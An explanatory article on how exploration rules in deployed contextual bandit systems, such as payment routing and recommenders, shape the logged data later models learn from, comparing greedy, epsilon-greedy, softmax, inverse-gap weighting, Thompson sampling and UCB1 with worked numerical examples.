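# How exploration in deployed learning systems shapes the data that later models are trained on

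## How a deployed system produces its own training data

Many machine-learning systems choose actions as well as make predictions. A payment processor's software decides how to submit a card payment to the bank, and a video site's software decides which clip to show next. Such a system picks one of several actions, receives a result only for that action, and stores the result. Engineers later train the next version on the stored results, which creates a feedback loop in which one model's choices determine the data its successor learns from.

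How much a later model can learn depends on exploration, which means choosing an action other than the one the current model rates best in order to see its result. A greedy system always takes the action its model rates best. Exploratory actions are usually worse, but they can supply information that a greedy system would never get. Designers must choose between uniform exploration, in which every available action is equally likely, and non-uniform exploration, in which an action's probability depends on its predicted reward or on the model's uncertainty about it.

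### One turn of the cycle

*Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing* (Vangara and Egg, 2024) describes such a cycle at Adyen, a large payment processor. Each payment arrives with a context of 56 features, including the amount, the country and the type of device. Software removes any action ruled out by the merchant's contract, the card network's rules or the risk of fraud, which typically leaves between 2 and 15 actions, with a median of four. The system picks one and sends the payment on. The reward is 1 if the bank authorises the payment and 0 if it refuses. The system logs the context, action and reward as one row. Engineers then retrain the model on a window of past days and deploy the new version, which chooses the actions for the next window. Each round of collecting data, retraining and deploying is a generation.

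*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) divides the cycle by which a deployed system produces its own training data into four steps (explore, log, learn, deploy) and describes a Microsoft service that carries them out. On a news site, the context is a reader's location and browsing history, the action is the article placed at the top of the page, and the reward is a click. For a cloud operator with an unresponsive machine, the context includes the machine's failure history, the action is how many minutes to wait before rebooting it, from one to nine, and the reward is the negative of the total downtime.

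Their log rows have a fourth entry, the propensity, which is the probability with which the system chose the recorded action in that context. Analysts can later use propensities to correct for the system having chosen some actions more often than others. The rule that set these probabilities and chose the logged actions is called the logging policy.

### Why the log is not an ordinary dataset

In ordinary supervised learning, the true label shows how good every possible prediction would have been. If a photograph shows a cat, then "dog" and "horse" are both wrong, whatever the model guessed. But when a deployed system chooses action A and a payment goes through, the result doesn't show whether action B would have worked too. Agarwal and colleagues call this partial feedback, in contrast to the full feedback of supervised learning, and Vangara and Egg use the term the same way. The textbook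 *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) instead calls it bandit feedback and reserves "partial feedback" for cases between bandit and full feedback, such as a shop that sells a song at one price and also learns that the customer would have paid any lower price.

Logging more data does not solve the problem. A news site has to show a group of readers both sports and politics stories to find out whether they prefer sports. In the news deployments that Agarwal and colleagues describe, the baseline systems did not explore, so nobody could use their logs to evaluate the articles they had not chosen.

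Engineers often train on such a log all the same, as if it were complete. The usual method is a supervised fit, also known as empirical risk minimization. It looks for the function f with the smallest average error over the n logged rows,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(r, f(x, a)),

where x is the context, a the action, r the reward, and ℓ a measure of the distance between the reward and the prediction. Every row counts equally, so an action with few rows has little weight in the result. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, imagine a log in which one action appears a million times and another a hundred times. The rare action contributes about one ten-thousandth of the rows, and a learner that must trade accuracy on one action against accuracy on the other will give up the rare one. The damage appears at deployment, when the system compares the two predictions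 and takes the higher. If the neglected prediction happens to be too high, the system picks the rare action on the strength of an error.

According to *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), the designers of a recommender system want the model with the smallest error over all pairs of users and items, but they can only minimise the error over the pairs in the log. If the log is a skewed sample, the two goals lead to different models, even when the log is very large.

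### The contextual bandit

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the contextual bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently. In the version in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018), each round starts with a draw from a fixed distribution, which produces a context and a loss for each of K actions. The learner observes the context, assigns a probability to each action, and samples an action from those probabilities. It then observes the loss for that action but not for the other K − 1. A policy is a rule that maps contexts to actions, and the learner aims to find a good one while limiting its losses during learning.

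The contextual bandit differs from the wider field of reinforcement learning in assuming that the action has no influence on the next context, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field. For example, the advertisement shown to one visitor does not change which page the next visitor is reading. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that such problems are so common on the internet that most applications do not even use the name "contextual bandit".

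The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Over T rounds without contexts, regret equals T times the mean reward of the best action, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the actions taken. With contexts, the best action varies from case to case, so the comparison is with the best policy.

### A running example

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, each time choosing among four actions, A, B, C and D, which succeed 90%, 88%, 80% and 60% of the time. These numbers are fictional, but a success rate around 90% is realistic, since about 90% of the 180 million payments in Vangara and Egg's dataset succeeded. The table gives the expected results of four ways of choosing among the actions.

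| Way of choosing | Rows for A | Rows for B | Rows for C | Rows for D | Successes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 88,000 | 2,000 |
| Random on 4% of decisions, otherwise A | 97,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 89,580 | 420 |
| Random on every decision | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 79,500 | 10,500 |

A greedy system ends up always choosing B if its first model underrates A. It then collects 100,000 rows on B, which succeed 88% of the time, just as a good model of B would predict, so nothing looks wrong. As long as the estimate for A stays below 88%, the retrained model will choose B again, with 2,000 fewer successes per generation than if it had chosen A. The new rows can't correct the estimate for A because they only contain outcomes for B.

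The system chooses at random on 4,000 of its 100,000 decisions (4%), giving each of the four actions an equal chance. About 1,000 of those choices are A, the apparent best action. The effective exploration rate, which is the share of all decisions where the system takes any other action, is therefore 3%. The propensity is 0.97 for A and 0.01 for each of the others.

Of the total regret of 420, D accounts for 300, C for 100 and B for 20. Yet a few dozen trials would be enough to show that D is bad, while a thousand rows are barely enough to distinguish B from A. With that many rows, B's success rate is known only to within about two percentage points either way, which is as large as the difference between the two actions. Non-uniform exploration is attractive mainly because it can move trials from D to B.

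### Diversity and coverage

A log's diversity is easy to confuse with its coverage. Diversity is how evenly the logged choices are spread over the actions. Coverage is the extent to which the log contains every context and action pair that a later model or policy will need. To see the difference, suppose that half of the 100,000 decisions concern domestic cards and half concern foreign cards. One system produces a split log by choosing at random between A and B for domestic cards and between C and D for foreign cards. Another produces a lopsided log by taking A except on the 4% of decisions where it chooses at random.

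| Log | Cards | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Domestic | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Split | Foreign | 0 | 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Lopsided | Domestic | 48,500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Lopsided | Foreign | 48,500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The split log is as diverse as possible, with 25,000 rows for each action. Its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that Vangara and Egg apply to the choice of actions, is 0. But four of its eight cells are empty, so nobody can learn from it whether A would work better than C on foreign cards. If foreign cards fail more often under every action, the totals will also make C and D look worse than they are. The lopsided log has a Gini coefficient of 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four actions, but every cell has at least 500 rows.

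Coverage also depends on the target policy, which is the new rule whose value analysts want to estimate from a log that another rule, the logging policy, produced. The split log is adequate for evaluating "A for domestic cards, C for foreign cards" but useless for "A for every card", because it has no rows in which a foreign card got A. Strehl and colleagues state the condition precisely, requiring that in every context the logging policy chose the target policy's action with at least some minimum probability. With 56 features rather than one, hardly any exact context recurs, so a model has to generalise from similar cases and coverage becomes a matter of degree.

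### Which feedback loop this is

A system's decisions can also feed back into it through routes other than its log. *A Classification of Feedback Loops* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five feedback loops by the part of the process that the decision alters.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system | Non-native speakers give up a voice assistant that serves them badly |
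| Individual | A person's real characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | A person's measured characteristics | A borrower gets a loan, repays it, and the credit score rises |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A lender charges a risky borrower more, which makes default likelier |
| ML model | Which rows enter the training or validation data | An employer learns about the skills only of the candidates it hired |

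Exploration directly affects the ML model loop. According to Pagan and colleagues, this loop is absent if the features and the outcome enter the dataset whatever the decision was. Hiring and lending are extreme cases of the loop, because a rejection produces no outcome. In recommender systems, users react only to the items they are recommended. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) use the same classification in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* and point out that these reactions can enter the test set as well as the training set. A model can then score well on held-out rows from the log because those rows have the same gaps as the rows it learned from.

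The contextual bandit fits the ML model loop but leaves out most of the other feedback loops. It assumes that contexts come from a fixed distribution, so past decisions cannot drive users away, alter their tastes or raise their credit scores. It can represent a decision's effect on the outcome if the designers treat low-interest and high-interest loans as separate actions with separate repayment rates. A model that treats a default on a high-interest loan as a fixed trait of the borrower ignores the effect of the interest rate.

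Real systems often contain several loops, and lending can have all five. Distinguishing between them still matters because better data can correct a model's errors about people but cannot reverse changes in the people themselves. Pagan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated platform of 1,000 users that recommends a single item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5. The users fall into two groups, with average interests of 0.7 and 0.3. In the version with an individual loop, recommending the item raises a user's interest and not recommending it lowers that interest, so the two groups drift to opposite extremes. A log with full coverage would record this drift accurately but would not reverse it.

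In the version with an ML model loop, users' interests stay fixed, but a user's response enters the training data only if that user gets the recommendation. The model's error soon falls to about zero for the more interested group but stays large much longer for the less interested group, because few of its members get the recommendation. That error eventually fades because the simulated responses are noisy, and a user from the less interested group occasionally has a click history good enough to get the recommendation. Those users' responses gradually supply the missing data.

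## Deciding whether to explore at all

In the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, noise in the users' clicks eventually supplied the data that the model lacked. A greedy system can recover from an early error this way without anyone planning it, but it can also repeat the error indefinitely. Deliberate exploration means giving up some successes, so it is worthwhile only where a greedy system is likely to keep repeating its errors.

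### How a greedy system gets stuck

Suppose two actions succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.5, whatever the context. The system tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher success rate so far. The two trials have four possible outcomes.

| Better action | Worse action | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | The system always takes the better action |
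| Fails | Succeeds | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | The system always takes the worse action |
| Fails | Fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | The first action to succeed wins for good |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | The averages tie, and either action can still win |

When the better action fails and the worse one succeeds, the better action has an average of zero. The worse action's average drifts down towards 0.5 but stays above zero because it includes a success. The system therefore never tries the better action again and loses 0.1 successes per decision, or 10,000 over 100,000 decisions. This happens with probability 0.2, so it adds 0.02 per decision to the expected regret, which grows in proportion to time. The system can also permanently abandon the better action after both trials fail. If it breaks ties at random, the worse action is the first to succeed in 45% of those cases, which raises the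 total chance of abandoning the better action to at least 29%.

The problem arises because the system keeps taking an overrated action until failures correct the estimate, but collects no new rows for an underrated one, like A in the running example. More trials at the start make a bad underestimate rarer, but they don't remove this asymmetry.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives general conditions under which this can happen. They depend on whether the model's assumptions allow a decoy, which is a false account of the rewards that is correct about one inferior action and makes that action look best. In the example, the decoy is a world where the better action succeeds 40% of the time instead of 60%, while the other still succeeds 50% of the time. No amount of data on the 50% action can distinguish that world from the real one. If the assumptions allow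 a decoy, a greedy system that starts with one trial of each action has some chance of staying on the wrong action forever. If they don't, its regret grows only logarithmically. For instance, a system that knew in advance that the two success rates add up to 110% could not get stuck, because learning that one rate is 50% would reveal that the other is 60%. The theorem doesn't show that greedy systems fail often, because the chance of getting stuck can be very small.

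### The case against deliberate exploration

Exploration has drawbacks beyond lost clicks or payments. It takes engineering work and needs management's consent. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, point out that exploring in lending, parole or drug trials also means knowingly giving one person a worse decision for the possible benefit of others. But they note that failing to learn can be unfair too, for example when police forces collect crime data only where they already patrol.

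Greedy systems often do well without exploring. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* turned supervised datasets into bandit problems by revealing only the chosen action's result, and the greedy method came a close second overall. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) reports that the greedy method beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of those 524 datasets. These datasets probably favor the greedy method, because every label in a classification task is correct for some rows and so every action is best in some contexts, whereas a deployed system may well have actions that are never best.

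Bastani and colleagues explain the success by the variety of the contexts. In their model each action i has an unknown vector of coefficients βᵢ, and its expected reward in context X is Xᵀβᵢ. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires a positive constant λ₀ such that, for every vector u,

λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀.

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the inequality inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures how much the contexts vary in the direction where they vary least. In words, the contexts on each side of any plane through the origin still vary in every direction.

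With two actions, a greedy system takes action 1 when Xᵀ(β̂₁ − β̂₂) is positive, where the hats mark current estimates. The estimates therefore define just such a plane, with action 1 on one side and action 2 on the other. However wrong they are, the condition guarantees each action at least a share λ₀/x²_max of the decisions, where x_max is the greatest possible length of a context vector. It also guarantees that each action's contexts vary enough for a regression to pin down all of its coefficients. The estimates then converge on the truth, and regret grows with the logarithm of time, which is the best achievable rate. (The proof also assumes that few contexts are near-ties between the actions.)

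Suppose the context is a single number spread evenly between −1 and 1. Any pair of estimates sends the positive contexts to one action and the negative contexts to the other, so each action gets half the decisions. An intercept lets each action have its own baseline success rate. With intercepts, the model's estimates can be higher for one action in every context, and the other action then gets no rows. Covariate diversity rules out intercepts for this reason. This restriction is severe because real actions commonly differ in their baselines, as A and D do in the running example.

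### Learning about one action from another

The conditions are milder if all actions share one vector of coefficients. Each action then has its own features, such as an offer's discount and duration, and the result of one action helps predict the results of the others. Kannan and colleagues let an adversary choose these features and then add a little random noise to them. They prove that the greedy algorithm's regret still grows no faster than the square root of time, up to logarithmic factors, although the bound gets worse as the noise shrinks. They call this a smoothed analysis because the noise removes the contrived cases in which the greedy algorithm fails.

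*Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) goes further and proves that the data a greedy algorithm collects can be enough to simulate a run of any other algorithm. Suppose the other algorithm would have taken an action with features x. The greedy log has no row for x, but it has rows for x₁ and x₂, which have x as their midpoint. Because rewards are linear in the features, the average of the two logged rewards has the right mean. Its noise has variance ½ instead of 1, so adding fresh noise with variance ½ gives a number with exactly the same distribution as the reward the other algorithm would have received.

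Simulating one of the rival's decisions takes a batch of Y greedy decisions, so after t decisions the greedy algorithm has at least as much information as the rival had after t/Y. If the rival's regret over T decisions is R₀(T), the greedy algorithm's regret, averaged over a known prior distribution of the coefficients, is at most about Y · R₀(T/Y). If the rival's regret is √T and Y is 100, this bound is ten times the rival's regret. Y grows with the inverse square of the size of the noise in the features, so the guarantee is weak when the features are nearly constant.

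All of this depends on linearity. Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys exist for almost all problems where the only assumption is that similar contexts and actions have similar rewards. Many deployed systems use flexible models such as boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees and do not assume linearity.

Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *RIE-Greedy* that training such models itself produces exploration. Training usually stops when the predictions stop improving on a randomly chosen part of the log, so retraining on the same log can produce a different model. In a simple case with two actions and no contexts, the model either learns the difference between the actions or, if training stops early, rates them equal, and the system then picks at random. The probability of stopping early is approximately the p-value of a test for equal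 success rates. After 100 trials of each action with observed rates of 60% and 50%, that p-value is about 0.15, so the action with the lower observed rate has about an 8% chance of selection. Thompson sampling, a standard rule for non-uniform exploration, would give it nearly the same chance.

They tested the idea in a simulation built from about 200,000 marketing emails, with 113 context features and 50 possible offers. Adding deliberate exploration brought little or no benefit, and they suggest initially using less than 5%, or even 2%, of decisions to try actions that appear inferior. But every run began with 1,000 uniformly random decisions, or 9% of all decisions in the runs with fixed rewards and 6% in those with changing rewards. The simulated customers' responses also came from a boosted-tree model, the same kind of model that was learning about them. In a simpler version with only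 two context features, a greedy system without early stopping did poorly.

### Where natural variation runs out

Some actions look inferior in every context. Bastani and colleagues replayed patient records for the blood thinner warfarin, with three dose levels as the actions. The high dose is best for very few patients, and the greedy algorithm never chose it. The algorithm still had the lowest regret of those compared, because there were too few patients for the benefit of learning about the high dose to outweigh the regret from exploring it. However, regret counted every wrong dose equally. If mistakes harm patients who need the high dose more than others, the greedy algorithm does badly, and a later model can't learn from its log how to treat them.

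A new action starts with no data. Kannan and colleagues show that if each action has its own coefficients, the greedy algorithm needs a "warm start" of several observations per action. Without it, regret can grow in proportion to time even when the contexts are noisy. The number of observations needed doesn't depend on how long the system will run, so a short trial period can be enough. Shared coefficients help only if the new action resembles the old ones. Slivkins and colleagues construct a case where one action's value depends entirely on a feature that no other action has. The feature's coefficient could be +1, which makes the action the best available, or −1, which makes it the worst, and data on the other actions can't be used to tell which is correct.

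Rewards can also change. A greedy system that takes A will detect a fall in A's success rate, but it will never detect a rise in D's from 60% to 95%. Even non-uniform exploration can be too slow to detect such a rise, because it steers trials away from actions that have looked bad. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit (2018)* therefore sets aside a fixed fraction of decisions for uniform exploration and otherwise uses a rule that favours promising or uncertain actions. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs (2025)* explains that a change detector needs a number of samples of each action that grows with the logarithm of the time horizon T. Without forced exploration, collecting that many samples of an inferior action would take time proportional to T. The exploration rate can also vary. In simulations in *Diminishing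 Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024), a diminishing rate generally gave lower regret than the usual uniform exploration.

Adding actions can either hurt or help the greedy algorithm. Bastani and colleagues' guarantee covers only two actions, and beyond that the algorithm's chance of success falls as actions are added. With hundreds of actions, however, it can do well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with at least √T actions, where T is the number of decisions, or about 316 actions for 100,000 decisions. After trying each action once, the greedy algorithm quickly discards the poor ones, and so many are close to the best that it is likely to settle on a good one. For rewards of 0 or 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is the larger of k and T/k, where k is the number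 of actions. Over 100,000 decisions, that is 10,000 with 10 actions but only about 316 with 316 actions.

In their simulations, a greedy algorithm restricted to a random subset of the actions beat every exploring algorithm they tried. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) also recommends greedy choice for many problems with large numbers of actions. Neither result helps a payment processor with a median of four actions to choose from. Greedy choice also concentrates the log on a few good actions, so it achieves low regret without providing the coverage that a later model may need.

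### Exploring only after a warning

An engineer rarely knows in advance whether the contexts are varied enough. Greedy-First, a procedure by Bastani and colleagues, starts greedily and checks as it goes:

1. Run the greedy algorithm for t₀ decisions, where t₀ is much larger than the number of actions times the number of features.
2. After each later decision t, compute Σᵢ = XᵢᵀXᵢ for every action i, where the rows of Xᵢ are the contexts in which the system took that action.
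3. If the smallest eigenvalue of any Σᵢ is below λ₀t/4, switch permanently to an algorithm with forced exploration. Otherwise, stay greedy.

If the context is a single feature equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, the eigenvalue is the number of rows for that action and λ₀ is ½. After 10,000 decisions, each action therefore needs at least 1,250 rows. With more features, the rows must also differ, because a thousand near-identical contexts leave the smallest eigenvalue close to zero.

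Bastani and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 10,000 decisions between two actions. When the contexts met the diversity condition, Greedy-First never switched to exploring. When they added an intercept, it switched in 69 of the 1,000 runs in one setting and 139 in another. With the intercept, the purely greedy algorithm got stuck in some runs, which made its average regret grow in proportion to time. Greedy-First had the lowest regret of all the algorithms because it explored in few of the runs where greedy choice was working.

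The test detects a shortage of varied data, which doesn't necessarily mean the system made a wrong decision. If some action is inferior in every context, Greedy-First will always switch to exploring eventually, even if the system was right to neglect that action. In the running example, B, C and D would each trigger the switch. An engineer can treat the switch as a prompt to decide whether to explore the neglected action or drop it.

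The constant λ₀ is also usually unknown. Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating it as the smallest eigenvalue at t₀ divided by 2t₀. This makes the test lenient, because an action that gets a few varied rows early on and none afterwards won't trigger the switch until decision 8t₀.

### A checklist

Natural variation is probably enough if all of the following hold. If one fails, it may be enough to explore only the actions concerned.

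- Each action already has rows from varied contexts. For a linear model, check the smallest eigenvalue for each action; for other models, count the rows by action and type of case.
- Each action is likely to be best for a fair share of cases, or never learning about it would do little harm, including to the few people it would suit.
- New actions share their important features with existing ones, or get a trial period.
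- Actions that the system has stopped taking are unlikely to improve.
- Nobody will need the log to estimate how a very different policy would have performed, since a greedy system's log lacks the coverage for that.

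## Choosing an exploration rule

Engineers who decide to explore need a rule that turns the model's predictions into a probability for each action. The rule affects how many successes they lose and which actions the log covers. The table compares seven settings in the running example, all with accurate predictions. Thompson sampling and UCB1 also depend on how much data supports each prediction, so they start with 1,000 earlier rows for each action.

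| Rule | Rows for A | Rows for B | Rows for C | Rows for D | Failures on B, C and D | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully uniform | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 18,000 | 10,500 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 4% | 97,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 720 | 420 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.005 | 98,201 | 1,799 | 0 | 0 | 216 | 36 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.05 | 55,306 | 37,073 | 7,485 | 137 | 6,001 | 1,531 |
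| Inverse-gap weighting, γ = 2,000 | 97,071 | 2,273 | 490 | 166 | 437 | 144 |
| Thompson sampling | 92,360 | 7,640 | 0 | 0 | 917 | 153 |
| UCB1 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows assume that engineers retrain the model only after all 100,000 decisions, as in a system that learns in batches.

### Uniform exploration

Under fully uniform choice, the system ignores its model and gives each of the K available actions probability 1/K. The log is as diverse as possible, and every row has the same propensity, so analysts don't need to correct for some actions being chosen more often than others. But the system loses 10,500 successes per generation, so companies usually confine fully uniform choice to a short period. In explore-then-commit, the system chooses uniformly at first and greedily afterwards. In the running example, a burst of 4,000 uniform decisions would lose 420 successes,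 the same number as if those decisions were spread over the whole generation. The burst supplies its data sooner, but afterwards the log gains no rows for B, C or D.

Epsilon-greedy does the spreading. For each decision, the system draws a random number. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and with probability ε it picks uniformly among all K actions, including the apparent best. The propensities are therefore

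p(best) = 1 − ε + ε/K, and p(a) = ε/K for every other action a.

With ε at 4%, B, C and D get 1,000 rows each, with 120, 200 and 400 failures respectively. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che and McInerney, 2025) explains that production recommender systems often use uniform exploration despite its drawbacks, because it is simple to run and works with any kind of model.

The value of ε overstates how much the system explores. A uniform pick lands on the apparent best action with probability 1/K, so the effective exploration rate is

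ε × (K − 1)/K = ε(1 − 1/K).

The difference is largest when few actions are available:

| Available actions | Effective exploration rate at ε = 4% | Rows for each other action per 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00% | 2,000 |
| 4 | 3.00% | 1,000 |
| 15 | 3.73% | 267 |

At Adyen, where a payment can have between 2 and 15 available actions, a single ε produces different effective rates for different payments. Payments with two actions get the lowest rate but the most rows for each alternative. To get an effective rate of 4% for every payment, an engineer has to set ε to 4% × K/(K − 1), which is 8% for two actions and 5.3% for four.

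Another option is to leave the apparent best action out of the random pick. *PinDCO* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that selects among versions of an advertisement with different images and layouts. The system selects the top-scoring version with probability 1 − ε and each of the other n − 1 versions with probability ε/(n − 1), so the effective exploration rate is ε. Comparing two systems that both "explore 4%" therefore requires knowing whether each one includes the apparent best action in the random pick.

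### Using the predicted rewards

Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, gives higher probabilities to actions with higher predicted rewards. If r̂(a) is the predicted reward of action a, then

p(a) = exp(r̂(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(r̂(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all available actions. The system computes these probabilities and samples from them. The temperature τ controls how much it explores: a high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a low one makes it nearly greedy.

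Under softmax, an action's probability falls exponentially with the gap between it and the best action. At a temperature of 0.005, B's gap of 0.02 is four times the temperature, so B's probability is e⁻⁴, or about 1/55, of A's. C's gap is 20 times the temperature, so the expected number of rows for C in 100,000 decisions is 0.0002. Softmax loses few successes here because almost all its exploration goes to B. Raising the temperature to 0.05 gets D 137 rows, but it also sends 37,000 decisions to B and loses 1,531 successes. No single temperature gives D a useful number of rows without wasting decisions on the middling actions.

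The temperature also has to suit the scale of the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Search Tree Size Minimization in Constraint Programming* (2025), which applies softmax to choices inside a scheduling solver, uses a fixed temperature of 1. With success rates between 0 and 1, that temperature would make the choices nearly uniform. In the running example, A would get 28% of the decisions and D would get 20%.

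Inverse-gap weighting makes probabilities fall much more slowly. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, use it in an algorithm called SquareCB, and credit the formula to work by Abe and Long from 1999. For each decision, the system does the following:

1. Predict the reward of each of the K available actions.
2. Find the action with the highest prediction.
3. Give every other action the probability p(a) = 1/(K + γ × gap), where the gap is the highest prediction minus the prediction for a.
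4. Give the remaining probability to the best action.
5. Sample an action, log the result with its propensity, and use it to update the model.

If γ is zero, the choice is uniform, and a larger γ makes it greedier. With γ at 2,000, the probability is 1/(4 + 40) = 1/44 for B, 1/204 for C and 1/604 for D, which produces about 2,273, 490 and 166 rows respectively. The effective exploration rate is 2.9%, almost the same as epsilon-greedy's 3%, but the regret is 144 instead of 420.

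The formula loses fewer successes in total than epsilon-greedy because it limits the expected loss from each action. Trying action a loses its gap, so the expected loss per decision is gap/(K + γ × gap), which is always less than 1/γ. Over 100,000 decisions with γ at 2,000, the expected loss from any action is at most 50 successes, as long as the predictions are accurate. The losses are 45 for B, 49 for C and 50 for D, compared with 20, 100 and 300 under epsilon-greedy.

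Inverse-gap weighting also helps when the model slightly underestimates the success rate of the best action. Suppose it predicts 87% for A and 88% for B, so B looks best. Epsilon-greedy then collects 1,000 rows for A, which leaves about a 2% chance that A's observed success rate still falls below 88%. Under inverse-gap weighting, A's apparent gap of 0.01 gives it a probability of 1/24, so it gets about 4,167 rows and the chance of repeating the error is negligible.

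### Setting γ

Foster and Rakhlin prove a bound on SquareCB's regret. They assume realizability, which means that the class of models contains one that gives the true expected reward for every context and action. Let R be a bound on the model's excess squared error, summed over T decisions, compared with the best model in its class. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

4√(KTR) + 8√(KT log(2/δ)),

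if γ = √(KT/(R + log(2/δ))).

If R grows only logarithmically with T, as it can for linear models, the regret grows roughly as √T. The regret of epsilon-greedy with a constant ε grows in proportion to T, though Foster and Rakhlin note that a better-designed version can reduce this growth to T^(2/3). For 100,000 decisions, ignoring constants, √T is about 316 and T^(2/3) is about 2,154.

These rates are little help in choosing the best setting for a particular system, because R is usually unknown and the formula for γ is cautious. If R + log(2/δ) were 10 in the running example, γ would be 200. The system would then log 12,500 rows for B, 4,167 for C and 1,563 for D, and lose about 1,135 successes, almost three times as many as epsilon-greedy loses at 4%. A setting of 2,000 loses far fewer, but it comes from tuning and has no support from the theorem. Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen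 parameter can make inverse-gap weighting behave almost greedily or almost uniformly.

The guarantee also weakens if no model in the class is correct. According to *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021), the bound then gains a term ε_T√K·T, where ε_T measures how wrong the best available model is. This term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, as does the regret of a system that keeps making the same mistake.

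Adyen's version of SquareCB departs from the theory in several other ways. Vangara and Egg use boosted trees and retrain them in batches instead of after every result. They train with cross-entropy, a measure of error suited to outcomes of 0 or 1, while the theory uses squared error. The set of available actions also varies from payment to payment. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the rule at Adyen, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will work there. In live tests SquareCB improved performance, though later generations of models sometimes did worse.

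### Using the model's uncertainty

Neither softmax nor inverse-gap weighting takes account of how much data supports a prediction. A success rate of 88% gets the same probability whether it rests on ten rows or ten thousand. Thompson sampling does distinguish between them. For rewards of 0 or 1 without contexts, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, give its usual form. The system represents its beliefs about each action's success rate by the distribution

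Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures),

which becomes narrower as rows accumulate. For each decision it draws one plausible success rate per action from these distributions, then takes the action with the highest draw. An action's propensity is the probability that its draw will be the highest.

With 1,000 rows for each action, the difference between the draws for A and B has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.014. B's draw is higher about 7.6% of the time, so B gets about 7,640 rows. C and D are far enough behind to get practically none. After retraining, B has so many rows that its distribution hardly overlaps with A's, and in the next generation B gets practically no rows either. Thompson sampling thus explores actions while their ranking is in doubt and stops once it is settled. This is efficient for finding the best action, but it leaves big gaps in the log's coverage.

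Exact beliefs are usually too hard to compute with contexts and a flexible model. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* uses a substitute called bagging, which trains N models on different random versions of the log. Each model learns from each row a random number of times, once on average, so it skips about 37% of the rows. The probability of an action is the share of models that rate it best. If nine of ten models favour A and one favours B, the propensities are 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B, and 0 for C and D. Vangara and Egg list Thompson sampling among the rules that need restrictive modelling assumptions. Bagging avoids those assumptions but requires training several models. Other work approximates the beliefs by simulation. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) examines how such approximations affect a variant of Thompson sampling that adds a bonus for bolder exploration.

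Upper-confidence-bound rules use uncertainty without any randomness. UCB1, the best-known version, computes for each action

(successes/N) + √(2 log t / N),

where N is the action's number of rows and t is the total number of decisions so far. The system takes the action with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as an action gets more rows and rises slowly while it is neglected.

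If UCB1 started without data and updated its scores after every decision, it would log roughly 81,000 rows for A, 17,000 for B, 1,700 for C and 230 for D, with about 580 fewer successes than always choosing A. Retraining in batches changes this because the scores stay fixed for a whole generation. With 1,000 rows each, all four actions have a bonus of 0.129, so A scores highest and UCB1 chooses it for all 100,000 decisions. A's bonus then shrinks to 0.015 while B's rises to 0.152, so UCB1 chooses B for the entire next generation, which yields 2,000 fewer successes than A would. In the generation after that, C scores highest, and the loss is 10,000 successes. Using context reduces this effect because different cases can have different top-scoring actions, but every case of the same kind still gets the same action until the next update.

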